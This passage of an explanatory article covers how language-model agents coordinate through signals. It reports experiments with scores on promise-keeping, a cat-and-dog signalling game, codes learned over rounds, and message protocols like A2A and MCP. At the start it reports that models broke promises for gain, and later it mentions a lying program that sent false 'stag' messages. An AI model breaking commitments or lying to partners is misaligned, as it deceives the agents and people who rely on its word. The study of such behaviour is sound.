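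When the models could gain by breaking a promise, they did so 73 per cent of the time if it didn't hurt the group and 38 per cent of the time if it did. People also break promises when it clearly pays, as most of Charness's senders did in the prisoner's dilemma.

None of these experiments tests models on the problem Aumann described. Testing it would require a high-risk stag hunt that rewards lying, played by models from different developers that are free to make their own promises. The payoffs that Clark and colleagues used in Manchester would work, since students there often promised to hunt stag and then didn't.

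### A light with no agreed meaning

A shared language doesn't help if players have to use a signal the language doesn't cover. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models the full cat and dog game, in which the sender can signal with the free light or secure 5 points for the pair by showing the receiver the pet. Each player also has a safe exit. The sender can end the game for 1 point, and the receiver can decline to guess for half a point.

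The next table gives average scores over five games for each pairing, with 10 points for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one.

| Sender | Receiver: Grok 4.5 | Receiver: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Receiver: DeepSeek V3.2 | Receiver: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Five games are too few to say much about any one pairing, but the average payoff across the twelve pairings of different models was about 2.9, well below the guaranteed 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only sender that earned exactly 5 every time.

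The models' reasoning in one game shows that they failed to coordinate because each found a different focal point in its knowledge of human culture. An earlier Gemini model recognised that either code was possible, then settled on "on" for cat because cat was the first option. GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog, because a light is an active warning. This is misunderstanding in Blume's sense, and here it was worse than not understanding, because a receiver who knew that the light was ambiguous could have taken the half point.

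Other models used the light without conveying anything. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max turned it on no matter which pet they saw, which amounts to babbling even if it was meant as a signal.

Greater ability didn't reliably solve the problem. When reasoning was raised from the lowest setting to the highest, Claude Opus 5 went from showing the pet 0 per cent of the time to 74 per cent, Grok 4.5 from 26 to 49 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 6 to 11 per cent. But more reasoning made some smaller models more likely to infer a shared code that didn't exist.

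Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy could make coordination worse. GPT-5.2 had shown the pet about three-quarters of the time, but when told it was playing with a copy, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whichever pet it saw. It apparently expected the copy to share its idea of the natural code, but its own idea of that code was inconsistent.

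Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that could play both roles, then paired programs from different models. In the cat and dog game, the programs averaged 9.75 when paired with themselves and −0.51 when paired with programs from other models. Many used order to choose a code. Some matched "on" with the animal whose name came first alphabetically, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which reversed the code. Alphabetical order would also fail between an English and a German description, since "cat" comes before "dog" but "Hund" comes before "Katze".

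The same habit worked well in a card game where the first player had to signal a card numbered 1 or 2 by choosing A or C. Nearly all programs from different models used A for 1 and C for 2. They averaged 9.53 out of 10, more than the 8 they could have secured without a code. Here a shared culture gave meaning to signals that nobody had agreed on, because letters and numbers each have one familiar order.

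Culture can also supply too many focal points. In a game where players had to choose the same lever, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another had a big red arrow. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would have worked if both sets of programs had followed it.

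### Learning the code during play

Language models did better when they could learn from experience. In a ten-round version, the sender saw which of two levers was correct and could send a square or a circle. In a harder version with private labels, the sender pressed a button marked "apple" or "banana" and the receiver saw a shape, but neither knew which button produced which shape. Always revealing the correct lever would earn 50 points in total.

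| Players | Sender chooses the shape | Private labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 82.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Programs written by different models | 25.5 | 51.2 |

The private labels are the important test, because the players couldn't use a shared habit to work out which button meant which lever. Copies of both models still scored far above 50, so they must usually have worked out a code from the results of earlier rounds. If Susan and Roberto had only two restaurants, they could do the same after one missed dinner.

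Programs from different models had more difficulty with this. Surprisingly, they scored lower when the sender could choose the shape. Private labels may have helped by making it obvious that the programs had to learn a code instead of assuming one.

Hayler and colleagues then gave every player a written principle to avoid any signalling code that an equally good code could replace. With this principle, all sixteen pairings in the earlier table scored exactly 5 in the one-round cat and dog game. But it stopped models from building codes when they had time to do so. In the ten-round game where the sender chose the shape, copies of Grok and GPT-5.2 just revealed the correct lever every time and scored 50. Like Other-Play, the principle prevented bad guesses about what a signal meant but did not give the signal a meaning.

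Memory affects whether a code lasts. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had language models develop a code using only the history of their exchanges. Agents that could keep a private notebook coordinated most reliably, scoring 0.867 with 25 signals available. Agents without one did best with a moderate number of signals and got worse as the vocabulary grew beyond that, because they had to work out the code again each round from a limited history.

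Larger teams also have to keep track of which messages each member can receive. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of language models on puzzles that divided information, communication and the power to act among the members. Some teams invented quite expressive codes, while others never established a shared one. Agents sometimes sent messages that a teammate couldn't perceive, even though the instructions had described that teammate's limitations.

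### What a message protocol can settle

Developers can spare their agents some of this work by agreeing on a protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging messages. Google released one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in 2025. Another, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects models with tools and data. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) describes both as ways of putting natural language into structured messages, with defined turns and functions that agents can call.

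An agent can use this structure to identify which part of a message is text, whose turn it is and how to request a particular function, but the structure doesn't determine how the agent should interpret the text. If one agent writes "I'll take the morning delivery", it might be making a forecast, an offer or a promise. Two developers could follow the same format and still build agents that interpret the sentence differently.

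A protocol could reduce this ambiguity by giving commitments a separate label and defining what an agent must do after sending one. The receiver would then know that the sender had made a promise, but would still need a reason to believe it. The lying program in the four-player stag hunt could easily have followed such a format, since each of its messages was a clear and correctly formed "stag".

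An agent needs a reason beyond the message itself to believe it. Mixtral stopped trusting the liar because it could see what the liar had done in earlier rounds. At a first meeting, an agent would need a reliable record of its partner's dealings with others. Developers could instead agree on penalties for broken commitments, but the messages would then no longer be cheap talk, because senders would be penalized for false ones.

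*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* argues that natural language is a weak basis for coordination between machines because it is imprecise and inefficient. It suggests that the deeper problem is that nobody designed the models for structured coordination. A more precise code might well suit agents that train together. But natural language has an advantage for agents from different developers because both sides already know it, whereas the codes that agents invented in training mostly failed with new partners.

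A protocol could also give meaning to a signal that had none. If every developer adopted a rule that "on" stands for the first animal on a published list, their models could use the light immediately and score 10 instead of 5. The models would succeed because their developers had agreed on a small shared language before the game began.
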